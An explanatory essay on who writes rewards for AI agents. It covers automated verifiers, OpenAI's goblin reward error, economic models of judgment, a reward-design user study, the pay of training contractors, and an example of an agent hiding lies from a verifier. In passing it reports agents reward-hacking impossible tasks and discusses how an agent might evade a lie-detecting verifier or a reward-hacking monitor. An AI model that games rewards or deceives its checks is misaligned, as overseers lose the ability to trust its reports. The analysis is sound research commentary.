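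Having other models check the tasks removes some of these errors. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that 12.4 percent of tasks in unrepaired web environments were marked as possible when they weren't, and that automatic verification and repair cut this to 2.3 percent. Impossible tasks are harmful because an agent that can't succeed honestly has more reason to hack, as *ImpossibleBench* and *EvilGenie* showed.

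Machine-written verifiers should also be compared with the ones people produce, which are far from perfect. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official verifiers of several benchmarks. DeepSWE's developers wrote its checks by hand, and in 36 of 106 tasks those checks gave full marks to a correct repair with one part removed. In MCP-Atlas, a judge model changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks. For a developer who needs thousands of environments, a generated verifier that is wrong one time in six may be no worse than one that people produce.

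### OpenAI's goblins

The case of the "Nerdy" personality shows how an error in an automated reward can go unnoticed and outlast the model it began in. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) reconstructs what happened.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases didn't seem especially alarming, and nobody traced the cause.

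The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with the words.

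Training applied this reward only when the prompt called for the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI describes a loop that could spread the habit further. Some of the model's answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts. Once those examples included goblins, the habit no longer depended on the reward.

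OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI resorted to an instruction in Codex's prompt not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

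No test score fell and no training measure jumped, so the usual checks missed the problem. A single mention of a goblin was harmless, and the pattern was visible only to someone who looked across many answers and already knew which word to count. Goblins are about the easiest such error to find, because the word is rare and odd. If a reward slightly favoured confident wording or agreement with the user, there would be no single word to search for, and the same loop could pass the habit on.

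The case also supports a more hopeful view of automation. A model helped find the faulty reward by comparing far more outputs than a person could read, and OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing behaviour. But people had to notice the strange behaviour and decide that it was a fault, and a model trained on the same data might well have rated the goblins favourably.

### The work that remains

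These methods remove most of the labour of producing a reward. People no longer have to write the code, adjust the weights, run the candidates or draft the first version of a rubric, and a developer can have thousands of environments without a programmer building each one. In robot control, where a simulator can test every candidate, the machine-produced reward is often better than an expert's.

The work left for people is mostly to supply the standard for judging the search's results, whether as a fitness function, a set of comparisons, a collection of expert texts or a sentence. They also have to make sure that the evaluator can observe what matters, and look for faults that the score doesn't register. Models are taking over parts of this work too, as when ERA-U replaced the benchmark score with a judge. If that continues, people may have to supply standards less often, but a mistake in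 any one of them will affect more rewards.

Better inference can't settle some of these decisions, because people want different things. The two raters who watched the robots agreed closely on whether a task was complete (a correlation of 0.83), but much less on whether the robot had done it naturally (0.54). Other decisions are easy once somebody raises them. In a few seconds, a language model could add a penalty for pressing too hard on a patient's arm, but someone first has to notice that the robot is doing it.

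## The forecast that reward writing will become a profession

If machines write most rewards and people supply the standard for judging them, supplying that standard could become a job. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto, forecast this in a 2017 Harvard Business Review article, which The Irish Times reprinted as *Rise of AI will raise importance of good human judgment*. They argue that AI makes prediction cheaper, which leads people to make more decisions. Decisions also need judgment, which they define as working out the reward to a particular action in a particular situation, so they expect judgment to become more valuable. They call the job of supplying it "reward function engineering".

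Their term covers more than writing rewards for training. A person may program the payoffs in advance so that a machine can act alone, or wait for the prediction and then judge the individual case, as a loan officer does after reading a risk score. Judgment could therefore become more valuable, as they forecast, even if few people write reward functions for a living.

### What a better predictor leaves open

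*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) illustrates the difference between prediction and judgment with a bank that must approve or decline a card payment. If the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent, the decision is obvious. If it isn't sure, it also needs to know how much each kind of mistake costs.

Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank $100 and a wrongly declined customer costs it $5. If the probability of fraud is $p$, approving the payment costs $100p$ on average and declining it costs $5(1-p)$. Declining is cheaper when $p$ is above 5/105, or 4.8 percent. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the general threshold as

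$$\tau = \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}}$$

where $c_{\text{FP}}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_{\text{FN}}$ the cost of a miss. If an annoyed customer costs $20 instead of $5, the threshold rises to 20/120, or 16.7 percent. The bank should then approve a payment with a 10 percent chance of fraud, which it should have declined before.

A better predictor can replace the 10 percent with a more accurate number, but it doesn't supply the $5 or the $20, and the bank may not know them either. Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, calls it highly unrealistic to assume that organisations know their payoffs, and finds the card example convincing because the costs that matter are long-term.

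But knowing these costs doesn't always become more valuable as prediction improves. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. Without a predictor, every payment has a 1 percent chance of fraud, so the bank approves them all whether an annoyed customer costs $5 or $20. A moderately good predictor narrows the frauds down to 1,000 payments, each with a 10 percent chance of fraud. A perfect one identifies all 100. The table shows the bank's losses if an annoyed customer really costs $20.

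| Predictor | Loss if the bank assumes $5 | Loss if the bank knows it is $20 | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Moderately good | $18,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Perfect | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With the moderately good predictor, a bank that assumes $5 declines the whole group, annoys 900 honest customers, and does worse than it would have with no predictor. With perfect prediction, neither figure matters. The forecast therefore depends on prediction staying imperfect, or on payoffs remaining unclear even when the facts are known. Much of the work people give to agents probably meets the second condition. For example, someone who can see every change an agent made to a software library may still not know whether faster code was worth a broken feature.

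### Where to put the payoffs

The bank could penalise missed frauds more than false alarms when it trains the predictor, or it could leave its costs out of training and apply the threshold afterwards. The first approach is standard practice in many high-stakes settings. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found in two applications that it can backfire, and that ignoring the costs in training and adjusting the predictions later would have worked better.

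Gans explains that developers usually combine the weighted penalties with other controls that discourage extreme predictions, and that together these may push two groups of payments with different fraud risks towards the same score. If payments with a 3 percent risk and payments with a 30 percent risk get the same score, no later rule can separate them. Keeping the costs out of training preserves the distinction and makes the costs easy to change. A manager who learns that an annoyed customer costs $20 can change one number without retraining anything or needing a professional reward writer.

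There are exceptions. Gans shows that building the costs in can be better when people find it too hard to turn probabilities into good decisions. *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) shows that maximising a model's accuracy is generally not the best aim if people will combine its predictions with their own checks, so a designer has to know how people will use the model.

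An agent trained by reinforcement learning is harder to adjust, because its reward shapes its whole policy and there is no separate cost figure for a manager to edit. Gans extends his argument to language models trained on human feedback. This training helps when the objective is stable and correct, but it makes the model less flexible when objectives change and can amplify errors in the reward. Trained agents are therefore more likely to create a need for specialists than are the prediction tools the 2017 article described.

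### Which kinds of judgment gain value

In the 2019 chapter's formal model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff may be high or low in each of two situations, without knowing in advance which it will be. Prediction reveals which situation holds, and judgment reveals whether the risky action's payoff in that situation is high or low. Judgment takes time, and delay reduces the payoff, so a prediction helps by letting the decision-maker avoid thinking about a situation that never arises.

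For example, suppose the two situations are equally likely. In each, the safe action gives a reward of 6, and the risky action gives 10 or 0 with equal probability. The table shows the average reward from the best strategy, depending on how much of the reward is left after the decision-maker has thought through one situation.

| Payoff left after judging one situation | Without prediction | With prediction | Value of prediction |
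|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.0 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 7.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

As judgment gets faster, prediction at first becomes more valuable, so the two are complements. When judgment takes almost no effort, the decision-maker can think through both situations in advance, and prediction adds slightly less value. Judgment about rewards is rarely that easy, so this result mostly supports the forecast. But Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people can judge payoffs and that doing so "is not a prediction problem". This assumption is now the weakest part of the argument, because a reward model predicts which answer a person would prefer.

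Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, found that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgment and lowers it for others. Suppose the risky action pays 10 in a good situation and 0 in a bad one, with equal chances, and the safe action pays 6. Without a prediction, the decision-maker chooses the safe action, because the risky one averages only 5. Noticing a hidden opportunity that adds 5 to the good outcome raises that average to 7.5, so the decision-maker switches to the risky action and gains 1.5 on average. Noticing a hidden cost of the risky action changes nothing, since the decision-maker would choose the safe action anyway.

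When the prediction is favourable, the decision-maker already plans to take the risky action, so noticing the opportunity no longer changes the decision. Noticing a hidden drawback of 5 does, because it lowers the value of the risky action to 5, below the safe action's 6. Better prediction therefore favours people who are good at finding reasons not to act. In reward design, the equivalent skill is noticing harm that a high score doesn't reflect, such as a robot pressing too hard on a patient's arm.

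More demand for judgment doesn't always mean more people doing it. In the 2019 chapter, programmers automate the most common cases because somebody has already worked out what to do in them, and they give the machine a default action for the rarest. People judge the cases in between. Suppose there are 100 kinds of case, and programmers have automated the 40 most common. If a predictor can recognise the 70 most common, people judge the 30 kinds that it recognises but programmers haven't automated. A better predictor that recognises 80 raises this number to 40. But if programmers then study people's decisions and automate another 20 kinds, only 20 are left for people. Agrawal and colleagues considered this possibility and didn't claim to know whether people would end up with more work or less.

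### The economists' later position

The same economists have since narrowed their claim that AI makes judgment more valuable. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) distinguishes opportunity judgment (recognising that work could be improved) from payoff judgment (knowing which action to take in a given situation). In their model, tools such as AI always increase the value of opportunity judgment. Payoff judgment, which is closer to writing a reward, gains value only if people succeed more often with the tool than without it.

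People might not succeed more often with a tool, because they put in less effort when it helps them. Suppose a success is worth 100 to someone who knows how to use it, and a person succeeds 60 percent of the time without the tool. If better payoff judgment lets that person use an extra one percentage point of their successes, it adds an average of 0.60 per attempt. If the person relies on the tool so heavily that the success rate drops to 55 percent, the same improvement adds 0.55. Agrawal and colleagues expect payoff judgment to become more valuable in general. But in the version of the model they use to study wages, the success rate is the same with and without the tool, so the value of payoff judgment doesn't change.

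Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have kept their main message in public. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025), they expect differences in judgment to increasingly determine who gains from AI, though they add that better AI may change which forms of judgment remain scarce. In an August 2025 interview, Agrawal said that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*).

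Goldfarb is less categorical in *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an interview on the Justified Posteriors podcast. He accepts that a machine with enough data can learn to predict people's judgment, and that people then "move up the stack" to broader decisions. He sees limits to this because there may never be enough data, tastes change, and people leave much of what they want unstated. He also admits he didn't anticipate how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems.

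Goldfarb described a manager at a large healthcare organisation who used to build AI tools and now hears 20 or more sales pitches a week and picks one or two. The manager knows which decisions the staff want to keep and who has the power to resist a change. Knowing this is a form of judgment about payoffs, but it is part of a management job. Goldfarb also said that a few companies could gain extraordinary power because AI scales the judgment they build into their models. One good reward can shape a model that millions of people use, so judgment could become far more valuable while only a few people earn a living from it.

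### What practitioners did when asked to write a reward

A separate profession is more likely if writing rewards takes a skill that related professions lack. Booth and colleagues tested 30 people who might be expected to have that skill because they had training or experience in reinforcement learning. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 17 were doctoral students, and the rest were master's students or advanced undergraduates. The study gave them an hour to train an agent and paid them $40, plus a $10 bonus if their agent finished in the top ten.

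The agent moves around a small grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. Its task is to avoid being hungry for as many steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward function consisting of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

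The instructions almost stated a correct reward, which was 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step. All the available algorithms could learn from this reward. Even so, 97 percent of participants added shaping, and 16 of the 30 (53 percent) submitted a reward that did not encode the task. In at least some layouts of the grid, an agent that maximised one of these faulty rewards would do worse at avoiding hunger than one trained on the simple reward.

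Many of these errors were easy to miss because they appeared only in some layouts. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were as far apart as possible. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the longest route took nine steps, and an agent that sets out after drinking has only a 39 percent chance (0.9 to the ninth power) of finishing it without becoming thirsty.

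One participant submitted these numbers:

| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

Each number is a reasonable grade for its state, but the agent maximises the total. Its best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink for the whole episode, never eating. This yields about 0.3 per step, or 60 over the episode, without the risk of a long and thirsty walk. About 83 percent of participants graded states one at a time like this, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up. Another participant said that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", since it would stay at the water, but still gave that state a reward of 0.5.

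Participants tried about four rewards on average. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68 percent) had overfitted, meaning they had already tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms than the one they submitted. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms but submitted one that scored 1,031.

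Such trials are hard to learn from because their results depend so much on the setup. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions under two values of the discount factor, which sets how much weight agents give to future rewards. The two resulting rankings of the reward functions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

These results suggest that people can understand learning algorithms without knowing how to write rewards. The study is weaker evidence that reward writing will become a profession, because most participants were students with an hour to solve one artificial task, and no group had training in reward design, so it can't show that such training helps. The researchers found the invalid rewards with a program that worked out the best policy in every layout. A designer could use the same check, at least when the world is small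 and the true measure of success is known, so adding up rewards is probably among the easier parts of the skill to automate. Booth and colleagues supplied the measure of success, but they point out that choosing one is often hard in itself.

### A call for a research field

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also thinks that too few people know how to design rewards, but he wants a research field devoted to it. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He is concerned about a future AI that learns from reward much as he thinks the brain does, and he expects it to be much harder to align than today's language models.

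To show why the problem is hard, he compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The first seems like a good idea and the second a bad one, but in practice they are the same, because either penalty applies only when the agent gets caught.

Suppose a lie always earns the agent 1 point, a detected lie loses it 2, and the verifier detects 60 percent of lies. Lying then loses 0.2 points on average. If the agent gets better at hiding its lies and the verifier detects only 40 percent, lying gains 0.2 points. Doubling the penalty makes lying a losing choice again, but only while the verifier detects more than 25 percent of lies. The designer therefore has to improve what the verifier can detect or find a different kind of reward. Byrnes hopes to learn from neuroscience, since the brain's innate rewards at least sometimes lead people to compassion and respect for norms.

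Commenters mainly disputed another of Byrnes's comparisons. He wrote that a person learns to drive with minimal instruction and a week of practice, while an AI needed dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. One commenter replied that learners have already spent years around traffic, and that people have redesigned cars, roads and signs for human drivers over more than a century. Another agreed and thought differences in reward explained little of the gap. When a third asked Byrnes why he believed the brain runs on reinforcement learning, he acknowledged that the idea is controversial and depends partly on how broadly one defines the term.

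These objections weaken his case that brain-like agents are the likely route to general AI, but the point about lying doesn't depend on that claim. Another commenter extended the proposal to language models, arguing that researchers mostly study the effects of the few rewards in use and rarely compare alternatives.

Such a field might succeed without creating a large occupation. A small number of researchers could develop methods that everyone else uses, just as most programmers use encryption without being cryptographers. A reliable general method could even reduce the number of specialists each project needs.

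### People who write incentives for people

Designing incentives for people is a much older problem. Steven Kerr's 1975 paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* collected cases that closely resemble reward misspecification, such as universities that hope professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research.

Prat describes a trade-off from research on organisations that helps explain why these problems persist. An organisation can give its leaders a simple, measurable mission, which motivates them strongly but may miss the real objective, or a vaguer mission that is closer to the objective but motivates them less. For example, an admissions office could aim to admit students who will get high grades, or students who will strengthen the university's reputation over decades. Only the first aim is easy to measure. People also adapt to whatever measure an organisation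 adopts, as when applicants turn to a consulting industry for advice on what admissions offices want.

Contracts, like reward functions, leave out situations that matter. Agrawal and colleagues quote the economist Jean Tirole's example of two parties who could easily foresee a rise in the price of oil but don't think to include it in their contract. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue that contracts between people still work because laws and shared norms fill the gaps. A removal worker paid by the box will still walk around a vase, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no laws or norms giving it a reason to do so.

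Agrawal and colleagues cite Herbert Simon's observation that employers often can't specify in advance what a worker should do in every circumstance, so employment contracts instead settle who has the right to decide. They expect that as AI creates more need for judgment, employers will rely more on subjective assessments of performance and less on objective measures. This would create more work for people who evaluate results, but not necessarily for people who write formulas.

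Incentive design did not become a single profession. Lawyers draft contracts, sales managers set targets, teachers write marking schemes and regulators set fines. Some people specialise, such as the compensation consultants who design executive pay, but they work on one kind of incentive. The general lessons, such as Kerr's, are short enough to teach to any manager, and most of the difficulty comes from having to understand the particular work.

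Rewards for AI agents differ in ways that favour specialists. An agent that tries to satisfy its grader won't fill gaps as a considerate employee would, so each reward needs more care. A developer may use the same reward for millions of attempts, which makes an expert's time easier to justify. Testing a reward also takes technical skills that most lawyers and teachers don't have.

People in each field are still likely to be the ones who know what counts as good work. Agrawal and colleagues ask whether the radiologist, a doctor later in the patient's care or someone in a new combined job should weigh the advantages and disadvantages of a biopsy. Goldfarb's recent work on automation suggests that the existing worker often keeps such tasks. In Justified Posteriors, he argues that when a machine takes over part of a job, the worker can concentrate on the rest and get better at it, which makes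 the rest harder to automate. But he also thinks that if machines become good enough at diagnosis, people trained differently from today's doctors might do the remaining work better.

The spreadsheet, which Agrawal and colleagues use as an example of a machine taking over mental work, is a useful precedent for reward writing. It replaced the recalculation that bookkeepers used to do and made accountants and analysts far more productive. Most people who build spreadsheets today do it as part of another job. If reward writing follows the same pattern, radiologists will write the rubrics for radiology reports, and a smaller group of specialists will build the tools for testing the rubrics.

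## Who writes rewards for AI agents today

Rewards for AI agents come from both AI specialists and experts in the work the agents are trained to do. Researchers and engineers at AI laboratories choose what to train on and test the rewards. Outside firms build many of the training environments, and lawyers, doctors, programmers and other experts write tasks and rubrics on contract. Companies keep much of this work private. The best general account is by Barber and Denain, who collected the views of 18 people at laboratories and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI.

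The demand for experts is fairly recent. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), the data supplier Scale AI began with contractors who labelled text and images, and gradually hired better-paid ones with doctorates and nursing degrees. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI for a living, explains that AI companies pay professionals to write down what makes a good financial analysis or advertisement because no program can test either.

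Start-ups that specialise in environments compete with older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing. One founder told Barber and Denain that the suppliers' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a laboratory could hire for it. Laboratories also build their own environments, which keeps their training plans secret and avoids the suppliers' profit margins. Software companies such as Salesforce are natural partners for environments based on their products.

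### From commission to training

Suppose a laboratory wants its agent to get better at spreadsheets and commissions a replica of Excel with 200 tasks. In one task, the agent has to turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region. The steps below combine practices that Barber and Denain describe.

| Step | Who does it | What they decide about success |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the kind of work | Researchers at the laboratory | Which abilities to reward |
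| Build the replica | Engineers at the supplier | What the agent can do and what the verifier can observe |
| Write the task and the correct answer | A contracted expert, such as an accountant | What the finished table should contain |
| Attempt the task without seeing the answer | A second contractor | Whether the task is possible |
| Run a model on the task | The supplier and the laboratory | Whether a high score means real success |
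| Train the agent | Engineers at the laboratory | When the task has become too easy to keep |

The laboratory has final say, but the accountant makes decisions that the laboratory may never notice. For example, if the sales data include refunds, the accountant has to decide whether to subtract them from revenue. That decision determines the correct answer for every attempt, and an agent that chooses differently gets no reward, even if many companies would prefer its choice.

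Several buyers want a model to succeed in at least 2 to 3 percent of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. A model learns nothing from a task it never solves, and the task may be impossible. This test can reject a sound task, because a model with a 2 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 27 percent chance of failing 64 times in a row. A single success could also be a reward hack. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

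Contractors often know little about the rest of the process. 凤凰网 reported on Katya, a pseudonymous former journalist who lost her marketing work to AI and joined a Mercor project. Several hundred people on the project wrote requests a user might make to a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Managers called the company buying the work only "the client", so the people defining a good answer didn't know whose model would learn from it or for what purpose.

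OpenAI also pays contractors to judge answers to real users. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, describes internal documents from one such project. A contractor reads a conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises several possible replies. The user, who knows what the request meant, takes no part in the rating. OpenAI's guide defines an excellent reply as one that shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. OpenAI therefore sets the general standard, and the contractor decides what it means in each case.

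### What environments cost

Most of Barber and Denain's sources say a task costs between $200 and $2,000, though a few complex software tasks cost $20,000 each. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, but one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack. At $200 to $2,000 each, the 200 spreadsheet tasks would cost between $40,000 and $400,000, probably more than the replica itself. A laboratory that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much as one that lets the supplier sell the same work to its competitors.

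Mechanize, a firm that sells training environments, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that laboratories should pay more for training tasks. It estimates that a typical attempt at a demanding task uses about 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which would cost $1.50 at $15 per million tokens. If training makes 320 attempts at the task, the computation costs $480. Mechanize expects this cost to rise about fivefold within a year, to about $2,400, so a laboratory that saves a few hundred dollars on a badly written task could then waste far more in training. The reasoning is sound, but Mechanize profits if laboratories accept it, and the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. With 32 attempts, the cost after the fivefold rise would be $240.

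There is no good total for spending on environments in 2026. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. For comparison, they cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

Mercor, one of the suppliers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 percent on a year earlier, according to a financial document reported by The Information and cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). About 91 percent came from companies that develop AI models, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. The revenue includes ratings and other training data as well as environments.

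### Pay and numbers of workers

Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports Bloomberg's findings on what recruiters offer experts. The Deep View summarizes an earlier Bloomberg story about Project Mercury, in which OpenAI hired more than 100 former investment bankers to write prompts and build financial models. At the low end, Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes The Guardian on people who rate answers for Google through the contractor GlobalLogic. The median below is based on 3,262 advertised rates, which may differ from what people earn. It comes from AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a job board that listed 4,968 openings on 5 December 2026.

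| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Rating answers for Google, starting pay | $16 to $21 |
| AI training jobs, median advertised rate | $50 |
| Software engineers | up to $120 |
| Former investment bankers, Project Mercury | $150 |
| Physicists | $170 |
| Lawyers | up to $400 |

Jobs inside a laboratory pay well and last longer than contract work. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Environment Scaling* role pays $350,000 to $850,000 a year, or about $175 to $425 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. A lawyer on contract can match that rate, but only while the work lasts. Katya had been counting on the money from her first project for a deposit on a flat, but the project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later.

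Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company has created "a new category of work" and has more than five million experts in its network. Mercor also says that about 30,000 professionals, or 0.6 percent of that number, work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网. The weekly figure is the better guide to employment, though both figures come from a company with an interest in looking large.

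Even the 30,000 mostly don't work full time, judging by Mercor's revenue. Two-thirds of $614 million is about $409 million, or $15.7 million a week. Shared among 30,000 people, that is about $525 each, or ten to eleven hours of work at $50 an hour. The same money would pay for about 7,900 full-time jobs at that rate, and fewer if Mercor's experts earn more than the median. These figures may come from different months, but they suggest that one of the largest suppliers provides work equivalent to thousands of full-time jobs.

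The growth of this work is easier to establish than its size. PYMNTS reports that data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States, and that experts now make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. However, a data annotator may label photographs or transcribe speech, so the ranking doesn't show how quickly reward writing is growing.

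### Whether it is an occupation

A specialised occupation normally has a stable job title, work distinct from that of related jobs, a body of skill, recognised training, and shared standards. Of these, reward writing clearly has only the body of skill.

Job titles for this work vary even within one company. Anthropic has advertised for a "Research Engineer, Environment Scaling" and a "Research Engineer, Universes", who builds very realistic environments for long tasks. Designing training environments is also central to its "Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator" job, although the title doesn't include it. Outside the laboratories, people who write tasks may be called AI trainers, annotators, evaluators or experts. AITraining.jobs has a separate category for agents and reinforcement learning environments, so a common title may yet emerge.

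Writing rewards is only partly separate from other jobs. Anthropic describes the Environment Scaling post as "a unique role" that combines machine-learning research, data operations and project management. The duties include managing suppliers, "including evaluation of data quality and reward design", and improving the checks that catch reward hacking. These two duties amount to reward engineering, but the same person also does research. Contractors divide the work more clearly, since some write tasks and others review them, but they write about their own professions.

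Writing good rewards takes a different skill from knowing how learning algorithms work, as Booth and colleagues' participants showed when most of them wrote faulty rewards for a hungry agent in a grid. One founder told Barber and Denain that people who write tasks need to know their field and be very good at prompting models, and that this matters more than a background in machine learning. Others wanted people who understand how people use AI products or have long experience of where the best models fail. One thought the best candidates are probably people who have created benchmarks that others use.

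No one needs a qualification in writing rewards to do this work. Anthropic's *Research Engineer* listing for the same team requires a bachelor's degree in a relevant field, or equivalent experience. The closest thing to a training route is Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, a four-month post for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Fellows receive $100,000 to $167,000 and mentorship from researchers, and their duties include "turning your expertise into working tests of how well Claude reasons in your field". Applicants need a doctorate or similar research experience in their own subject, but experience writing rubrics or evaluations is helpful rather than required. Contractors get much less preparation. When Mercor offered Katya a second project on a Sunday evening, the introductory video call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

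Companies have their own standards but share almost none. OpenAI's guides are internal documents, and Barber and Denain found that the industry doesn't even use the words "environment" and "task" consistently. The closest thing to a shared standard in their interviews was the rule of thumb about a 2 to 3 percent success rate, which is a test of whether a model can learn from a task, not whether the reward is right.

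These job advertisements all come from Anthropic, and other laboratories may divide the work differently. A new occupation would also fail some of these tests at first. It matters more whether reward writing is coming closer to passing them or becoming part of other jobs.

### Absorption into other jobs

Some reward writing is already becoming ordinary engineering work. Anthropic's advertisement for a software engineer to work on reinforcement learning data lists experience of "creating environments, rewards, graders, or training data" as preferred, not required, so it apparently expects a good engineer to learn this on the job. A founder also told Barber and Denain that laboratories are doing substantially more of the work themselves instead of leaving it to specialist suppliers.

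A small group of specialists may still build the tools that everyone else uses, as with spreadsheets. For example, one sample project for Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Reward Models Platform* job is a system that lets researchers quickly test new rubric designs on small models before using them on large ones. Such a tool makes specialists more productive, but it also lets less experienced people find their own mistakes.

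Other parts of the work may stay with the professions. A lawyer who writes rubrics for a few hours a week is still a lawyer, and would be much less valuable as a judge of legal work if they didn't keep up with the law. Foody's plans for Mercor suggest the same. He wants to test agents against each company's systems, policies and quality standards, and the people who know those best already work there. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects less than a third of its revenue to come from AI model companies by 2030, and most of the rest to come from start-ups and large businesses. If that happens, an insurance company's claims managers could end up defining success for its agents as part of their job, perhaps with a supplier's help.

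Some of the work doesn't use expertise, even though suppliers describe their workers as experts. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a young journalist who checks AI-generated videos for errors and inappropriate content. He said he felt he was "not using journalism skills at all" and did the job to support his freelance work.

### Automation, and the contractors who automated themselves

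Models already write rubrics and environments, and some employers seem to want them to replace human raters as well. Internal GlobalLogic documents seen by Wired suggested that the company was using its raters' work to train a system to rate Google's answers automatically, according to Slashdot's summary of the report, *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*.

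Mercor's forecasts for investors are consistent with a smaller role for people. The company expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 percent by 2030. Contractors could then receive at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue, compared with about 67 cents now. Their total pay could still grow if revenue grows faster than their share shrinks. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds replicas of business software for training agents. Some researchers expect such training environments to replace human feedback in some cases.

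Some contractors have automated their work without permission. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three people who worked on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors. Two said employers had dismissed people for using AI. One of the three admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

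Reviewers of contractors' work may not use AI either, including Grammarly and AI translation, according to an internal document. They also may not use AI detectors, because these are unreliable. Instead they look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. They must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Developers who use a monitor to catch reward hacking face the same problem. Like an agent, a contractor earns a reward for whatever passes the check, which can include a chatbot's answer.

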